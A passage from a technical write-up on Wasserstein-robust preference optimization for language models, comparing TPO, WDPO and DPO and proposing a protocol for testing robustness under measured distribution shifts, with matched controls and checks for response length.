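The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because a policy that guessed at random would show no drop. On Qwen, WDPO loses 0.7 points under the combined shift and TPO loses 1.7, but TPO is more accurate on both the unshifted and the shifted data.

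Most of TPO's gain over DPO in this benchmark comes from moving the prompt embeddings, which lets the adversary create inputs the training set didn't contain. This component alone raises Qwen's average accuracy under the combined shift from DPO's 82.60 to 84.37, two-thirds of the full method's gain. Robustness to label flips alone reaches 83.24, and changing the group shares alone gives 82.06, slightly worse than DPO.

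The paper also tests general ability on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and finds that robust training mostly doesn't damage it. The largest improvement is on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the 8-billion-parameter model scores 75.4 with DPO and 79.6 with TPO at a label radius of 0.005. TPO with a label radius of zero scores 77.6, so the label component accounts for about half of that gain. Some scores fall slightly. For example, the smallest model drops from 31.6 to 31.0 on MuSR, a reasoning test, at a label radius of 0.05.

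### What accuracy and win rates miss

Preference accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward gap. Doubling every gap would make a policy much more confident without changing its accuracy. Accuracy may therefore not reflect the main effect of Wasserstein training in simple cases, which is to reduce confidence.

In the example with cited sources, the policies with fitted probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 all prefer the response with more sources, so they have the same accuracy on any test set. Their losses are different. The columns below give the loss when annotators choose the response with one more source 60%, 80% or 90% of the time:

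| Training | Loss at 60% | Loss at 80% | Loss at 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.105 |
| Against reweighting | 0.727 | 0.507 | 0.398 | 0.072 |
| Against transport | 0.696 | 0.526 | 0.441 | 0.116 |

DPO is best on the unshifted data, where the share is 80%. The policy trained against transport has the best worst-case value, and the one trained against reweighting has the lowest worst-case regret. Reporting only accuracy would make the three policies look equal, and testing only on the 60% set would make the transport-trained policy look clearly best.

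The 60% set is at a distance of 0.4 from the training data and the 90% set at 0.2, both outside the radius of 0.1 used in training. The theory gives no guarantee at those distances beyond what a policy's sensitivity implies. But shifts in deployment won't be limited to that radius, so a test should include such sets and label them as outside the ball.

### A test protocol

The first step is to check whether the radius changes the policy at all, either by logging the training weights or by comparing runs with the same random seed but different radii.

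The control is the same procedure at ε = 0, with the same seed pairs, prompts, number of sampled responses and training steps. If the experimenters try five radii and keep the best, the control should also get five attempts, for example with different learning rates. Otherwise the robust method benefits from selection. The raw win rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the best of five equivalent runs is on average 4.9 points above their mean. Keeping a separate shifted set for the final test removes this advantage.

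Each setting needs several runs, which should be paired by using the same seed set and random seed at both radii. Even without pairing, five runs per setting would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points for a difference in raw win rates, and ten runs about ±4. Length-controlled rates may need fewer runs. Generating, judging and training on 58,000 prompts takes around ten hours on four A800 GPUs, based on timings from Chu and colleagues. Five pairs of runs would take about 100 hours, plus time for the initial DPO training and the solver, though sorting can replace the solver.

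Measured shifts are easier to make than they sound. Let P be the distribution of held-out pairs from the original population and Q that of pairs from a different one. A test set that takes a share s of its pairs from Q and the rest from P is at distance

W1((1 − s)P + sQ, P) = s · W1(Q, P).

If Q is at distance 0.5 and the training radius is 0.1, a test set with 10% of its pairs from Q is inside the ball, one with 20% is on the edge and one with 50% is well outside. These distances are measured from the population the training pairs came from, so sampling error adds to them. For a ball on reward gaps, the experimenters have to compute the distance separately for each policy.

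Testing many values of s is unnecessary. A fixed policy's average loss on the mixture is linear in s, for the same reason as in the emotion test, so its losses on P and Q determine all the others. Regret is convex in s, so it is also largest at one end. It is more useful to test different kinds of Q: new users, reworded prompts, a later month, a known share of flipped labels, and at least one shift that makes the training labels more reliable, since that is where a cautious policy is most likely to lose.

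The report should give the DPO loss as well as accuracy on each test set. The highest loss across the sets estimates the worst-case value for the shifts tested. Estimating regret also requires a comparison policy, which the experimenters can get by training with DPO on a separate sample from the shifted distribution. That policy may not be optimal, so the regret estimate can be too low. The report should present both estimates alongside the loss on unshifted data, to show how much performance was lost there by training for robustness.

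Response length needs a separate check because a policy can gain on many benchmarks at once by learning to write more. Every win rate should be reported with the average response length. For preference pairs, it is also useful to look at the subset where the two responses have nearly equal lengths. If the robust policy's advantage over the ε = 0 control disappears on that subset, the training changed how much the policy favours long answers, and the follower has not been shown to affect anything else.
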